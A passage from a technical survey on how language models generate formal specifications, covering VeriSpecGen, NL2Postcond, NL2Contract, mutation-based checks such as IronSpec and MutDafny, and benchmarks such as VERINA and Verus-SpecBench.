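In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) also divide the work, but they start by splitting the requirement. Their system, VeriSpecGen, takes a problem description and a function signature and returns a precondition and postcondition in Lean. One of their examples asks for the most frequent element of a list. The Lean code below illustrates the steps, assuming that ties are resolved in favor of the element that appears first.

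**Splitting the requirement.** A model breaks the description into statements that each express one testable property:

1. The list is not empty.
2. No element occurs more often than the result.
3. If several elements are equally frequent, the result is the one that appears first.

**Writing tests.** For each statement, a model proposes valid inputs and, where they exist, invalid ones. A reference program produces the correct outputs, and the model changes these to create incorrect ones. VeriSpecGen records which statement each test belongs to. For example, the correct output for the list [1, 2] is 1, and the incorrect output 2 tests the rule about ties.

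**Drafting the contract.** The model translates the statements into Lean, if possible with a separate clause for each. Suppose it forgets the ties:

```
def pre (xs : List Int) : Prop := xs ≠ []

def post (xs : List Int) (y : Int) : Prop :=
  ∀ z ∈ xs, xs.count z ≤ xs.count y
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and `xs.count z` is the number of times z occurs in the list. The postcondition doesn't need a separate condition that y is in the list, because an absent element has a count of 0 and the list isn't empty.

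**Checking it.** VeriSpecGen turns each test into a small theorem. For the list [1, 2] and the incorrect output 2, the theorem is

pre [1, 2] ∧ ¬ post [1, 2] 2.

Lean's automation proves the opposite, because 1 and 2 each occur once and the draft accepts either. If the automation can't decide a test, a language model judges it.

**Repairing one clause.** The failed test belongs to the statement about ties, so the model receives that statement, the test and the current contract. It adds a clause and leaves the rest alone:

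```
def post (xs : List Int) (y : Int) : Prop :=
  (∀ z ∈ xs, xs.count z ≤ xs.count y) ∧
  (∀ z ∈ xs, xs.count z = xs.count y → xs.idxOf y ≤ xs.idxOf z)
```

The expression `xs.idxOf y` gives the first position of `y` in `xs`. The new clause requires that no equally frequent element appear earlier, so the contract now rejects 2.

A contract can pass the tests and still be wrong. If the model had written a clause choosing the smallest of the tied elements instead of the first, the contract would still accept 1 and reject 2 for the list [1, 2]. The list [2, 1] exposes the difference, because its first element is 2 and its smallest is 1. VeriSpecGen therefore asks a model for new tests designed to break the finished contract, and starts another round of repair if any of them do.

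Ye and colleagues evaluated VeriSpecGen on VERINA, a benchmark of Lean programming tasks whose own tests VeriSpecGen never saw. Each method that revised its drafts could do so up to 25 times. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which the final specification passed:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.0 | 29.3 |
| The model judges and revises its own draft | 72.2 | 27.0 |
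| Revision after failed tests, without splitting the requirement | 73.8 | 20.9 |
| VeriSpecGen without the search for further faults | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| VeriSpecGen | 86.6 | 50.3 |

Nearly half of the stronger model's improvement over one attempt came just from rereading and revising its work. The smaller model got worse when it did that, and worse still when it received failed tests without being told which part of the requirement they concerned. Knowing where a fault lies seems to help most when a model can't find it alone. But a model can be too small to benefit much, since one with 4 billion parameters improved only from 15.8 to 23.0.

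The reference program is a weak point because, in this evaluation, a language model wrote it from the same description as the contract, so both could contain the same misunderstanding of the requirement. An altered output may also be correct, in which case a test that rejects it pushes the contract towards being too restrictive.

### Training models to write specifications

Researchers can also train a model on examples instead of giving it more elaborate instructions. In *Automated Generation of Code Contracts* (2024), Greiner, Bühlmann and colleagues collected about 14,000 Java methods with JML contracts from 73 open-source projects. They fine-tuned CodeT5 and CodeT5+, two small models already trained on code, by continuing their training on these examples. Given a method's source code, the trained model returned `requires` and `ensures` clauses. On projects not used for fine-tuning, more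 than 95% of these clauses compiled, and the majority were logically valid. But because the input was code, the model learned to describe what programs do, with no separate statement of what they were supposed to do.

Collecting 14,000 contracts required searching several public code hosts, and newer languages such as Verus have fewer contracts to collect. Self-training avoids this shortage by training a model further on its own verified output. *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (2024) does this for Verus proofs, first filtering the specifications by automatic quality scores. The filter is necessary because trivial specifications have trivial proofs, and a model trained on many such pairs would learn to pass the verifier but not to prove anything useful. The filter isn't perfect, and the paper discusses a proof with a low-quality specification.

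Ye and colleagues trained models on records of VeriSpecGen's work. To collect these records, they ran VeriSpecGen with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 11,981 contest problems, and it produced a passing specification for 6,842 of them. Training the 4-billion-parameter model only on requirements paired with finished specifications lowered its VERINA score from 14.7 to 9.5. Adding the intermediate steps (splitting requirements, diagnosing failures and making repairs) to the training data raised the score to 30.3. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 29.4 to 30.4 with finished specifications alone and to 47.6 with the intermediate steps.

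This suggests that models learn more from seeing how someone corrects a specification than from seeing the corrected version. But the second training set was about 18 times larger, so some of the benefit may come from its size. The training also lowered the smaller model's score on the 2025 edition of a mathematics competition from 46.7 to 23.3.

### Should the model see the implementation?

Many of these systems give the model the program, either with the requirement or alone. The code settles details that a comment leaves out, and the model needs it to write loop invariants. But the model may then describe what the program does instead of what it was meant to do.

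In *Seeking Specifications*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write contracts for 50 C programs in ACSL, a specification language for C. They prepared four versions of each program: the original, one with a subtle bug, one with uninformative function names, and one with both changes. The model received only the code and wrote three contracts for each version. They also read the reasoning it produced before each answer.

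The model identified the program's purpose in all but three of nearly 600 runs. It detected the bug in 110 of 150 runs with the original names, and about as often without them. Yet in every reasoning trace that Granberry and colleagues examined, the model wrote that it would specify the code as given. One program, meant to recognize palindromes, compared the first letter with the null character that ends a C string. The model explained the mistake correctly, then wrote a contract that matched the faulty code.

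The prompt asked for annotations describing "the functional behavior of the program", so the model was arguably following its instructions. Granberry and colleagues got contracts closer to the intended behaviour when they changed the prompt to mention possible bugs and ask for that behaviour, but they don't report how often this worked. They also claim in their introduction that models almost always targeted the intended behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the default they describe later. *Specify What?* (Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson, 2024), an earlier version of the work that used GPT-4, also concluded that the method captured intent. The safer conclusion is that recognizing a bug and leaving it out of the contract are separate steps, and that the second depends on the instructions.

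Warnings from other tools can also lead a model to write a contract that fits the code rather than the requirement. When Granberry and colleagues gave the model reports from EVA, which looks for possible run-time errors such as numbers growing too large for their type, it wrote more preconditions. Such a precondition prevents an error by forbidding the input that causes it, but if the requirement allows that input, the program needs to be fixed.

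Faria and colleagues' Dafny pipeline gives the model the code, the comments and the test assertions. The verifier checks the tests using only the method's contract, not its body. For example, if a test searches the list 1, 4, 4, 6 for 3 and asserts that the result is -1, the verifier can prove the assertion only if the postcondition rules out every other result. A postcondition that is too permissive therefore fails even when the code is correct.

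The researchers compared the resulting contracts with expert-written ones and found that 106 of 110 were logically equivalent. This was a favourable setting, because most of the programs came from a public collection of basic problems. The other four contracts matched the code but not the comment. In one, the comment asked for an index at which x occurs, but the code happened to return the first such index, and the model included "first" in the postcondition. In the other three, the model omitted a restriction on the inputs, such as requiring a non-empty array, because the code safely handled the inputs that the restriction would have excluded.

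Ordinary tests missed these faults. In the search example, one test looks for 3 in the list 3, 2, 1, 3 and asserts that the result is index 0 or 3. The overly restrictive contract implies that the result is 0, so the test passes. Faria and colleagues therefore added assertions that the verifier should not be able to prove. The comment doesn't guarantee that the result is 0, so if the verifier can prove that it is, the contract is too restrictive. With this feedback, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four contracts.

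All these programs were supposed to be correct. If a program has a bug, a contract that matches the requirement can't pass the verifier, and a repair loop will push the model to change the contract to fit the bug. A test that covers the bug prevents this, because no contract can then satisfy both the code and the test. Faria and colleagues' editor extension then shows the user the version with the fewest errors and lets them decide whether the code, the contract or the test is wrong.

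Ye and colleagues compromise by letting VeriSpecGen run a program to find the output for a given input, while hiding the program's code from the model that writes the contract. This keeps the model from copying the program's structure, such as a left-to-right scan. Bugs can still affect the contract, because a wrong output becomes a test that the contract must accept. None of these studies gave the same model the same requirements with and without the code, so it is still unclear how much the code helps or harms faithfulness. However, De Millo and colleagues' argument about independence favours withholding the code when the contract is meant to find bugs in that program.

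## What can tests and deliberate errors reveal about a specification?

One example can refute a contract, and a larger set of examples can give a rough measure of its quality. The measurement has two sides. A specification should accept input-output pairs that people know to be right, and it should reject pairs that somebody has deliberately made wrong. Let φ(i, o) mean that a postcondition accepts output o for input i, let T be a set of correct pairs, and let M be a set of altered ones. The two checks are:

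φ(i, o) is true for every (i, o) in T

rejection score = (pairs in M for which φ is false) ÷ (all pairs in M)

Neither check is useful alone, because `ensures true` accepts every correct pair and `ensures false` rejects every altered one.

### The shared elements of two arrays

GPT-4's contract for finding the elements that two arrays share, which reviewers had labelled "strong", passes the check on correct pairs and does badly on altered ones. This is a condensed form of the Dafny code that Lahiri gives:

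```
method Shared(a: array<int>, b: array<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall x :: x in r ==> (x in a[..] && x in b[..])
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] != r[j]
```

`a[..]` is the full list of elements in `a`, so `x in a[..]` is true if `x` occurs in `a`. The first `ensures` line requires every element of the result to occur in both arrays, and the second forbids repeats in the result.

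One of the tests has the arrays 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, which share 4 and 5. The correct output, [4, 5], satisfies both lines, so the contract passes this test. But the contract also accepts the wrong output [4], which omits the 5. The first line holds for x = 4 because 4 is in both arrays. It holds for x = 5 because 5 is not in the result, which makes the left side of the implication false. The contract also accepts the empty list, because the left side is then false for every x.

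The repair is to replace the one-way implication `==>` in the first line with the two-way `<==>`, which means "if and only if":

```
ensures forall x :: x in r <==> (x in a[..] && x in b[..])
```

For the output [4] and x = 5, the right side is now true and the left side false, so the contract rejects the output. The table compares the two versions:

| Output | Is it right? | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
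|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |
| [5, 4] | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |
| [4] | No | Accepted | Rejected |
| [ ] | No | Accepted | Rejected |
| [6] | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| [4, 5, 5] | No | Rejected | Rejected |

A tester can put a deliberate mistake in a program's output, or in the program itself, and check whether the specification rejects the result. A tester can also change the specification and check whether the original program still satisfies it. Researchers call the altered output, program or specification a mutant.

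### Altering the program

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, used buggy program mutants to grade the postconditions generated with their NL2Postcond prompts. They counted a postcondition as correct if it held for the reference program's output on every test input. For each correct postcondition, they then calculated the share of mutants it caught. A postcondition caught a mutant if it was false for the mutant's output on at least one test.

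Endres and colleagues created program mutants by having GPT-3.5 write 200 solutions to each problem and keeping those that failed a test. Mutants are usually made by changing one operator in a working program, for example `<` to `<=`, but they thought such mutants stay too close to the original, because a person may write a subtly wrong program with a different kind of loop or different library calls. Some problems yielded few failures, so they requested another 200 solutions with a deliberate error. After they removed mutants that failed the same set of tests, each problem had between 4 and 233, with a median of 55.

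The problems were the Python tasks in HumanEval+, which have an average of 775 tests each. Three models each wrote ten postconditions per problem for each prompt. The table shows the results when the models were given only the requirement. "Natural" mutants are failed attempts to write a correct program.

| Model and prompt | Correct postconditions | Natural mutants caught | All mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
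| GPT-4, detailed | 63% | 81% | 85% |
| GPT-4, simple | 77% | 40% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5, detailed | 46% | 62% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5, simple | 55% | 44% | 55% |
| StarChat, detailed | 21% | 13% | 24% |
| StarChat, simple | 25% | 16% | 24% |

For both GPT models, the simple prompt produced more correct postconditions, but each caught fewer bugs. Endres and colleagues classified by hand 900 postconditions that GPT-4 wrote from the simple prompt, and nearly half included a check on the result's type, such as whether it is an integer. Postconditions with such checks caught 14% of natural mutants on average, while those that equated part of the result with another expression caught 82%.

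The study also compared the same prompts with and without the reference program. Including the program made no significant difference to correctness on these problems. It raised the share of mutants caught by about 5%, but this increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers suspected that more of the postconditions simply reimplemented the reference program.

They then tested postconditions on real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of 835 historical bugs in open-source Java projects. Each bug comes with the faulty code, the corrected code and tests that distinguish the two. The prompts required a fairly recent version of Java, so only 525 of the bugs, in 840 functions, could be used. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed every test on the corrected code and failed at least one on the faulty code.

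GPT-4 and StarChat together caught 64 of the 525 bugs, or 12.2%. One was in a routine that wraps text for display. Its documentation described the parameter `width` as the number of characters per line, but the code made every line after the first too long. Without seeing the code, GPT-4 wrote an assertion that no line of the output is longer than `width`. Daikon, an older tool that infers conditions from a program's runs, does poorly at this task because its conditions describe what the faulty program does. Daikon produced a condition that separated faulty from corrected code for only three of the 101 bugs that either NL2Postcond or TOGA, a neural test-writing tool, had caught, and two of those conditions were wrong in general.

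The 12.2% result comes from 2023 models that are several generations old, and current ones may do much better. Pooling 40 postconditions per function, from two models and two versions of the prompt, also raises the figure. Lee and Heo measured each prompt separately and found much lower counts for NL2Postcond, 6 and 14, on a similar set of Java methods. A developer looking for an unknown bug also doesn't have the corrected code to check postconditions against. In GPT-4's better configuration, 73% of the postconditions compiled but only 39% were correct, so about a third of all the postconditions would have raised an alarm on correct code.

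GPT-4 caught 47 bugs when the prompt included the faulty function and 35 when it didn't. Some of this gain probably comes from assertions that compiled more often. A model that sees faulty code might copy the bug into its contract, but that risk didn't outweigh the benefit here.

Endres and colleagues ran the mutants on tests. A verifier can instead check a mutant on all inputs at once, as in Richter and Wehrheim's NL2Contract study. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) presents a tool that makes small changes to a Dafny program and verifies each changed version against the original contract. One of its examples is again the search for shared elements. Deleting the `if` block from the loop makes the program always return an empty list, but Dafny still verifies it.

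A mutant that verifies suggests a weak specification but doesn't prove it, because the change may not have affected what the program does. Amaral and colleagues applied the tool to 794 Dafny programs, read 284 of the surviving mutants by hand, and found five weak specifications. A failed verification can also be misleading, because changing a loop may break an invariant or the proof that the loop ends, even if the postcondition allows the new behaviour.

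*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) confirms that each surviving program behaves differently from the original by running the two side by side until their outputs differ on some input. One example computes how many rungs somebody must add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. An existing benchmark labels its contract as strong, but the postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 verifies. For a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the substitute returns 0. Anyone with Dafny can repeat both the proof and the run without trusting the tool that found them.

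### Altering the output

Altering outputs requires only test cases, not a program, so a tester can check a contract before anyone has written code for it. If the contract is an ordinary Python assertion, the tester inserts the input and the output and runs it.

Dafny contracts are harder to check this way. The repaired contract for shared elements contains `forall x`, where x can be any integer, and no computer can try them all. A person could rewrite the condition as a loop over the two arrays. Agarwal and colleagues solve the problem by having models write Verus specifications in an executable form. Lahiri leaves the contract unchanged and uses the verifier to test it, a method he calls symbolic testing.

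He replaces the body of the method with one that fixes the inputs and returns the output from the test. In simplified form:

```
{
  assume a[..] == [3, 4, 5, 6];
  assume b[..] == [5, 7, 4, 10];
  r := [4, 5];
}
```

The `assume` statements only set the inputs here, although they can hide a gap in an ordinary proof. Dafny then tries to prove that this program meets the contract. If the proof succeeds, the contract accepts the input-output pair. The proof should fail for an altered output such as [6].

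A failed proof might also mean that the verifier stopped without reaching a result. To address this, Lahiri tests altered outputs only after Dafny has proved the contract for all the correct ones. The proofs for a correct output and its altered version differ in a single value, so he conjectures that a verifier that can handle the first can usually handle the second.

His tool made up to five altered outputs per test. It flipped Booleans, raised or lowered integers by a random number from 1 to 10, changed or appended a character in strings, and removed or inserted an element in lists of integers. He applied it to 153 Dafny specifications, mostly written by language models, which came with reviewers' labels and three tests each. At the time of publication, the tool could handle 64 of them.

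The tool's simple parser couldn't parse many of the others, but some were hard to verify for a more basic reason. To confirm that 97 is prime, the solver has to consider every smaller number as a possible divisor, which it doesn't do automatically. A contract that counts the true values in an array by recursion requires the verifier to unfold the definition once per element. The 64 are therefore probably easier than the rest, at least for a verifier.

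Lahiri reports that the scores matched the labels in a large majority of cases, though he gives no exact rate. With few exceptions, specifications labelled "strong" rejected more than 66% of the altered outputs and those labelled "weak" rejected fewer. At least three "strong" labels were wrong. The contract for shared elements scored 0.6, because it accepted [4] and [5]. Another was meant to describe the largest difference between two elements of a list, but it required only a number at least as large as every difference, so it would accept an answer of a million. The third, for removing one array's elements from another, had the same one-way implication as the contract for shared elements. The check on correct pairs also exposed the miscopied test cases, such as 25 for the cube of 5.

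The score depends heavily on which alterations the tool makes. All three tests for shared elements have two-element answers, so dropping one element can produce only two different outputs. The faulty contract accepts both, but it rejects every output with an inserted element. With five alterations per test, two of them deletions, the contract scores 0.6. With ten different alterations per test, it would score at least 0.8, well above the line that separated strong from weak. A single accepted wrong output, such as [4], is more informative than the average because a person can see what is missing.

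### Altering the specification

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a program that Dafny has already verified against a specification that the program's developers trust. It then changes one operator at a time in the specification and checks whether the same program, with the same proof, also satisfies the changed version.

Their example of a faulty contract is useful for seeing how this works. A sorting method has a single postcondition, that each element of the output is at most the next one. Nothing connects the output with the input, so a method that always returns an empty list passes. Suppose the tool changes "at most" to "less than". The mutant then goes through three checks:

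1. The tool discards any mutant that is equivalent to the original postcondition or weaker. A program that satisfies the original would satisfy it automatically, so nobody would learn anything. Here the mutant is stronger, because it also forbids repeats.
2. It discards mutants that make the specification trivially true.
3. It runs the proof again with the mutant in place. The empty list has no repeats, so the proof succeeds and the mutant survives.

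A surviving mutant means that the program does something more specific than its contract requires. In this case, the contract allows outputs with repeats but the program never produces any, which is suspicious for a sorting method. The actual fault is that the contract doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input. The developer still has to find this fault, because no change to a single operator could add the missing requirement. For preconditions, the tool reverses the comparison and looks for weaker preconditions that the program can also handle.

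A surviving mutant may be harmless, because a contract can deliberately leave open a choice that every program has to make. Goldweber and colleagues found 61 surviving mutants across 14 specifications and judged that 13 of them reflected choices left open on purpose.

They report ten specification bugs in six verified open-source systems, but found only two of them through mutants. One was in daisy-nfsd, a file server whose specification allowed two operations to return an error every time. The other was in a protocol for the Ethereum blockchain. Its model of an attacker was too vague about which signed votes the attacker could create, which could have led to a violation of the protocol's safety property.

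Five of the other bugs came from a much simpler check of whether the postconditions mention all the inputs and constrain all parts of the output. It showed, for instance, that the contract for an encryption library's `Encrypt` method would accept a single zero byte as the encrypted form of any message. The remaining three came from small proofs that the researchers wrote by hand about particular inputs and outputs. These improve on Lahiri's similar symbolic tests by adding a second proof attempt. To test whether the sorting contract rejects the output 42, 500 for the input 42, 1, 500, the tester asks Dafny to prove that it does. If that fails, the tester asks Dafny to prove that the contract accepts the pair. If the second proof succeeds, it demonstrates the fault, so the tester doesn't have to guess why the first one failed.

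IronSpec can miss a fault because it reuses the existing proof. In the search for shared elements, changing `==>` to `<==>` repairs the contract, and a correct program satisfies the result. But Amaral and colleagues point out that Dafny needs an additional loop invariant to prove this. Without it, the proof fails and IronSpec would discard the mutant that fixes the contract. IronSpec may also find nothing when the program and the contract share a mistake, since it only detects differences between them, which is a serious limitation if one language model wrote both.

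### Where the tests and the mistakes come from

Each of these methods assumes that a set of tests, a reference program or a verified implementation is correct. A disagreement between a test and a contract doesn't show which one is wrong. Lahiri's miscopied tests were easy to recognize because the cube of 5 is simple to calculate, but an expected output for a scheduling problem would take more work to check. Some tools therefore show proposed tests to the user, who confirms or rejects them.

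Too few tests can make a contract look better than it is. Endres and colleagues examined 900 postconditions by hand and found that gaps in the HumanEval+ tests affected 1.1% of them, all on one problem that involves negative inputs. With the much smaller original HumanEval test suite, 7% of GPT-4's apparent successes, counted over ten attempts per problem, would have been false.

Unrealistic mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose a contract requires only that a count not be negative, and the right answer is 3. If a tool adds or subtracts a number from 1 to 10 at random, 7 of the 20 possible changes give a negative number, so this nearly empty contract rejects 35% of them. But it would accept 4, which an off-by-one error would give. In the study by Endres and colleagues, mutants with deliberate errors were also easier to catch than natural ones, which is why the scores for all mutants in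 the table are almost always higher.

Lahiri argues in his later article that altered outputs should reflect the errors that people and AI systems actually make. *SpecRL* (2026) partly does this by having a language model propose wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept, such as boundary values or off-by-one results. Agarwal and colleagues use inputs that programming contestants devised to break each other's solutions. Mistakes chosen this way are harder to catch, but a model that proposes wrong outputs may overlook the same cases as the model that wrote the contract.

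### Requirements that allow several outputs

An altered output can still be correct. If the task is to return the shared elements in any order and a tool reverses [4, 5], a faithful contract accepts the result, which lowers its score. This is one reason Lahiri measures the fraction of altered outputs that a contract rejects instead of requiring it to reject all of them.

Other methods assume that only one output is right. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes LeetProof, a system that looks for a second output the postcondition accepts and treats any it finds as a fault. This avoids having to invent realistic mistakes, but it works only for requirements with a single answer.

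Silva and colleagues go further and use Dafny to prove that a contract allows at most one output for each input. They write a small method that calls the program twice with the same input and asserts that the two results are equal. Dafny reasons about a call using only the contract, so it can prove the assertion only if the contract guarantees that the results are equal. They call such a contract strong, and one that allows two different outputs for some input weak.

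By this definition, the repaired contract for shared elements is weak because it allows both orders, but it is still faithful. A contract can also be strong and unfaithful. If the requirement asks for the leftmost position of k, a contract that specifies the rightmost position allows exactly one output for each input, but for the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, that output is the position of the last 20 instead of the first.

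Silva and colleagues produced proofs of strength or weakness for 3,910 methods from two benchmarks. In one of these, the collection from which Lahiri took his specifications, the proofs contradicted 20 of 218 human labels. In 19 of those cases, the reviewers had labeled the contract "strong", but the proof showed that it allows more than one output. Some of these are probably real oversights like the ones Lahiri found. In others, the contract may leave a harmless choice open, because the reviewers were judging whether it matched the requirement, not whether it allowed a single answer.

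### Inputs that nobody tested

A perfect score on both checks is compatible with a badly wrong contract. Take the original contract for shared elements, with its one-way implication, and add a line:

```
ensures |r| == 2
```

The new contract accepts the correct output in all three of Lahiri's tests, because the arrays in each test share exactly two elements. It also rejects every altered output that his tool can make, since dropping or inserting an element changes the length. It therefore scores 1.0, the same as the repaired contract. But for the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [3, 4, 5], no output can satisfy it, including the correct one, [3]. If the arrays share three elements, it rejects the correct output and accepts any two of the shared elements.

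A competent model would not write this line for this problem, but a contract can rely on a coincidence in its tests in less obvious ways. Trying to verify a correct program against the contract would expose the error, because the proof must cover every kind of array and the program can't always return two elements. A proof would not expose the opposite fault, a contract that is too permissive only on inputs the tests leave out, because a correct program still satisfies it. The tests would also miss this fault because they never show a wrong output on those inputs.

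## How often do current models get the specification right?

Several benchmarks measure how often language models write faithful specifications. They cannot check a specification directly against what the writer of the requirement meant, so each uses a substitute, such as a reference program, a collection of tests or a reference specification. The best success rates in these studies range from under 2% to almost 99%, and much of that spread comes from the choice of substitute.

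### Asking for preconditions as well

The NL2Postcond prompts asked models for assertions about a function's output, without a separate condition on its inputs. Richter and Wehrheim's benchmark, NL2Contract, uses the same 164 Python problems from HumanEval+ but asks for a full contract, with both a precondition and a postcondition. The models were given each function's signature and docstring, but not the reference program.

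For the task of finding the largest prime factor of n, a faithful contract in the NL2Contract format looks roughly like this:

```
def largest_prime_factor_contract(n: int) -> int:
    try:
        assert n > 1
        assert not is_prime(n)
    except AssertionError:
        return                     # invalid input, so no alarm

    result = largest_prime_factor(n)

    assert n % result == 0 and is_prime(result)
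    assert not any(n % i == 0 and is_prime(i)
                   for i in range(result + 1, n))
    return result
```

The assertions before the call are the precondition, and if one fails, the check ends without reporting a bug. The assertions after the call are the postcondition, and a failure counts as a bug. The check now ends before the program runs for n = 1, the input that caused the false alarm with the older prompt's postcondition. For n = 12, a buggy program that returns 2 passes the first postcondition but fails the second, because 3 is a larger prime factor.

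To score a contract, Richter and Wehrheim used CrossHair to compare it with the reference program and reference precondition. CrossHair treats the inputs as unknowns, follows the paths through the code, and uses a solver to search for values that cause a failure. An invalid input that the contract accepts also counts as a failure. A contract was "sound" if CrossHair found no failure within 60 seconds. This is weaker than a proof because CrossHair may run out of time before covering every input.

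They then tested the sound contracts on the mutants that Endres and colleagues had collected. Each mutant comes with inputs on which it goes wrong, and a contract passed only if it rejected every mutant on those inputs. In a harder version, CrossHair had to find the revealing inputs itself. The table gives percentages, based on ten answers per task:

| Model and prompt | No failure found in 60 seconds | Rejected every mutant, inputs supplied | Rejected every mutant, CrossHair finds inputs |
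|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, postcondition only | 13.0 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5, full contract | 81.1 | 39.5 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o, postcondition only | 13.4 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o, full contract | 72.8 | 31.4 | 25.2 |
| CodeQwen 2.5, postcondition only | 11.5 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| CodeQwen 2.5, full contract | 66.7 | 18.4 | 12.9 |

The jump from 13.0% to 81.1% for GPT-5 comes mostly from the preconditions. An answer without a precondition accepts every input the function's signature allows, so it fails whenever the reference precondition excludes any of them. Between 76% and 82% of the postcondition-only answers failed this way, compared with 10% to 12% of the full contracts. When Richter and Wehrheim added the reference precondition to both kinds of answer, so that only the postconditions could be wrong, the contract prompt led by only about ten percentage points.

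The 39.5% figure for GPT-5 is ambiguous. Richter and Wehrheim define it as the share of sound contracts that also reject every mutant, which would make it 32% of all GPT-5's contracts, but they discuss it as a share of all contracts. The GPT-4o row for postconditions fits the second reading better. About 220 of its 1,640 answers (13.4%) were sound. If only 4.8% of those also rejected every mutant, that would be about 11 answers, too few for the 15 tasks reported to have at least one. On either reading, fewer than 40% of GPT-5's contracts passed both checks. Given ten attempts per task, GPT-5 produced at least one contract that passed both on 83 of the 164 tasks.

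Richter and Wehrheim also tested the contracts on real bugs. Python-by-Contract is a collection of solutions to introductory programming exercises, and 31 of its buggy solutions contain mistakes in the implementation. CrossHair can confirm 19 of these with the reference specification. With contracts from any one of the three models, it found 14. With postconditions alone, it found between 3 and 5, and most of its alarms were false.

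One bug was in a function that converts a 24-hour time into the angles of the clock's hands. The programmer had forgotten the hours from noon onwards. GPT-5's postcondition-only answer required every angle to be at least 0 and less than 360, which is enough to expose the bug at 12:00. But CrossHair reported a failure at hour -1, minute -1, second -1, where the buggy program and the reference program behave identically. GPT-5's full contract restricted the inputs to valid times, and CrossHair then reported a failure at 12:00.

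The advantage of contracts over postconditions alone disappeared with Pynguin, a tool that generates test inputs by random search, because it spent much of its time searching for inputs that satisfied the preconditions. It found 7 or 8 bugs with contracts and 6 to 9 with postconditions alone.

A contract can also fail because the reference program is wrong. One exercise asks for an approximate square root, and the models' postcondition required the square of the result to differ from the input by less than a given tolerance. For the square root of 2 with a tolerance of 0.25, the reference program returns 1.5. The square of 1.5 is 2.25, which differs from 2 by exactly 0.25, so CrossHair reports a violation. Richter and Wehrheim judged that the models had read the documentation correctly and reported the inconsistency to the dataset's developers.

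### Tests from programming contests

Verus-SpecBench, a benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, scores specifications using only tests, without reference programs. Its 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. The site's official tests pair valid inputs with correct outputs, so they can only reveal specifications that are too restrictive. To find specifications that are too permissive, the benchmark uses "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break a rival's program after it has passed the official tests.

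A hack can supply several kinds of test. If Codeforces rejects the input as invalid, the precondition should reject it too. If the input is valid, the precondition should accept it, and the postcondition should accept the rival program's answer if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. The wrong outputs come from programs that people submitted as real attempts, so they are more realistic than random changes to a right answer. An average task has 21 invalid inputs, 80 valid inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong ones.

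For each test, the evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. If Verus can prove neither, the evaluator compiles the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it, turning a `forall` over a range of positions into a loop, for example. Agarwal and colleagues extended an existing Verus feature for this to cover sets, multisets, maps and quantifiers over several variables. A quantifier over all integers still can't compile, so the benchmark can fail a faithful specification for using one. This probably affects few tasks, since at least one model wrote a specification that compiled and passed every test on at least 86% of the benchmark's tasks.

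The models worked as agents, meaning that they could read documentation, edit files, run Verus and revise their drafts. Each had 75 minutes and $2.50 per task. They could see three sample tests, all of which a faithful specification should accept. A specification succeeded only if it gave the right verdict on every test, including the hidden ones. The second column below counts only the tests that a specification should accept:

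| Model | All tests (%) | Tests to accept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8 | 76.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3 | 31.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5 | 24.8 |

GPT-5.3-Codex's score drops by almost 19 points when its specifications must also reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. On a benchmark that tested only right answers, it would appear close behind Gemini. The sample tests may contribute to the drop, since an agent that checks its draft against them won't find out if the draft accepts too much.

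The three open models, whose developers publish the trained weights, scored low for a different reason. In several of the four groups of tests, most of their failures were syntax or compilation errors, so their scores reflect unfamiliarity with Verus as well as misread requirements. The budget also affects the scores, because providers charge differently for text that a model has already processed, and a slow connection leaves time for fewer revisions.

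Success also depends on task difficulty. Gemini, the best model, passed 90% of the easiest tasks but only 50% of the hardest.

A single score doesn't show how much a model's results on individual tasks vary between attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex attempted the whole benchmark three times and got similar scores of 57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6%, but it solved 439 tasks (75.6%) at least once and only 202 (34.8%) all three times. A user who makes several attempts will therefore often have a faithful specification among the drafts, but will still need a way to recognize it.

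### Comparing with a reference specification in Lean

Two Lean benchmarks compare the model's specification with one that people wrote. The first comes from Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, and has 189 tasks drawn from Dafny collections and student coursework. Let P and Q be the reference precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ the generated ones. A faithful answer has to satisfy four conditions for all inputs x and outputs y:

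| Condition | What it means if it fails |
|---|---|
| P(x) ⇒ P′(x) | The precondition is too restrictive |
| P′(x) ⇒ P(x) | The precondition is too permissive |
| P(x) ∧ Q′(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y) | The postcondition is too permissive |
| P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ⇒ Q′(x, y) | The postcondition is too restrictive |

(VERINA calls a precondition "sound" if it meets the first condition, the opposite of Agarwal and colleagues' usage.)

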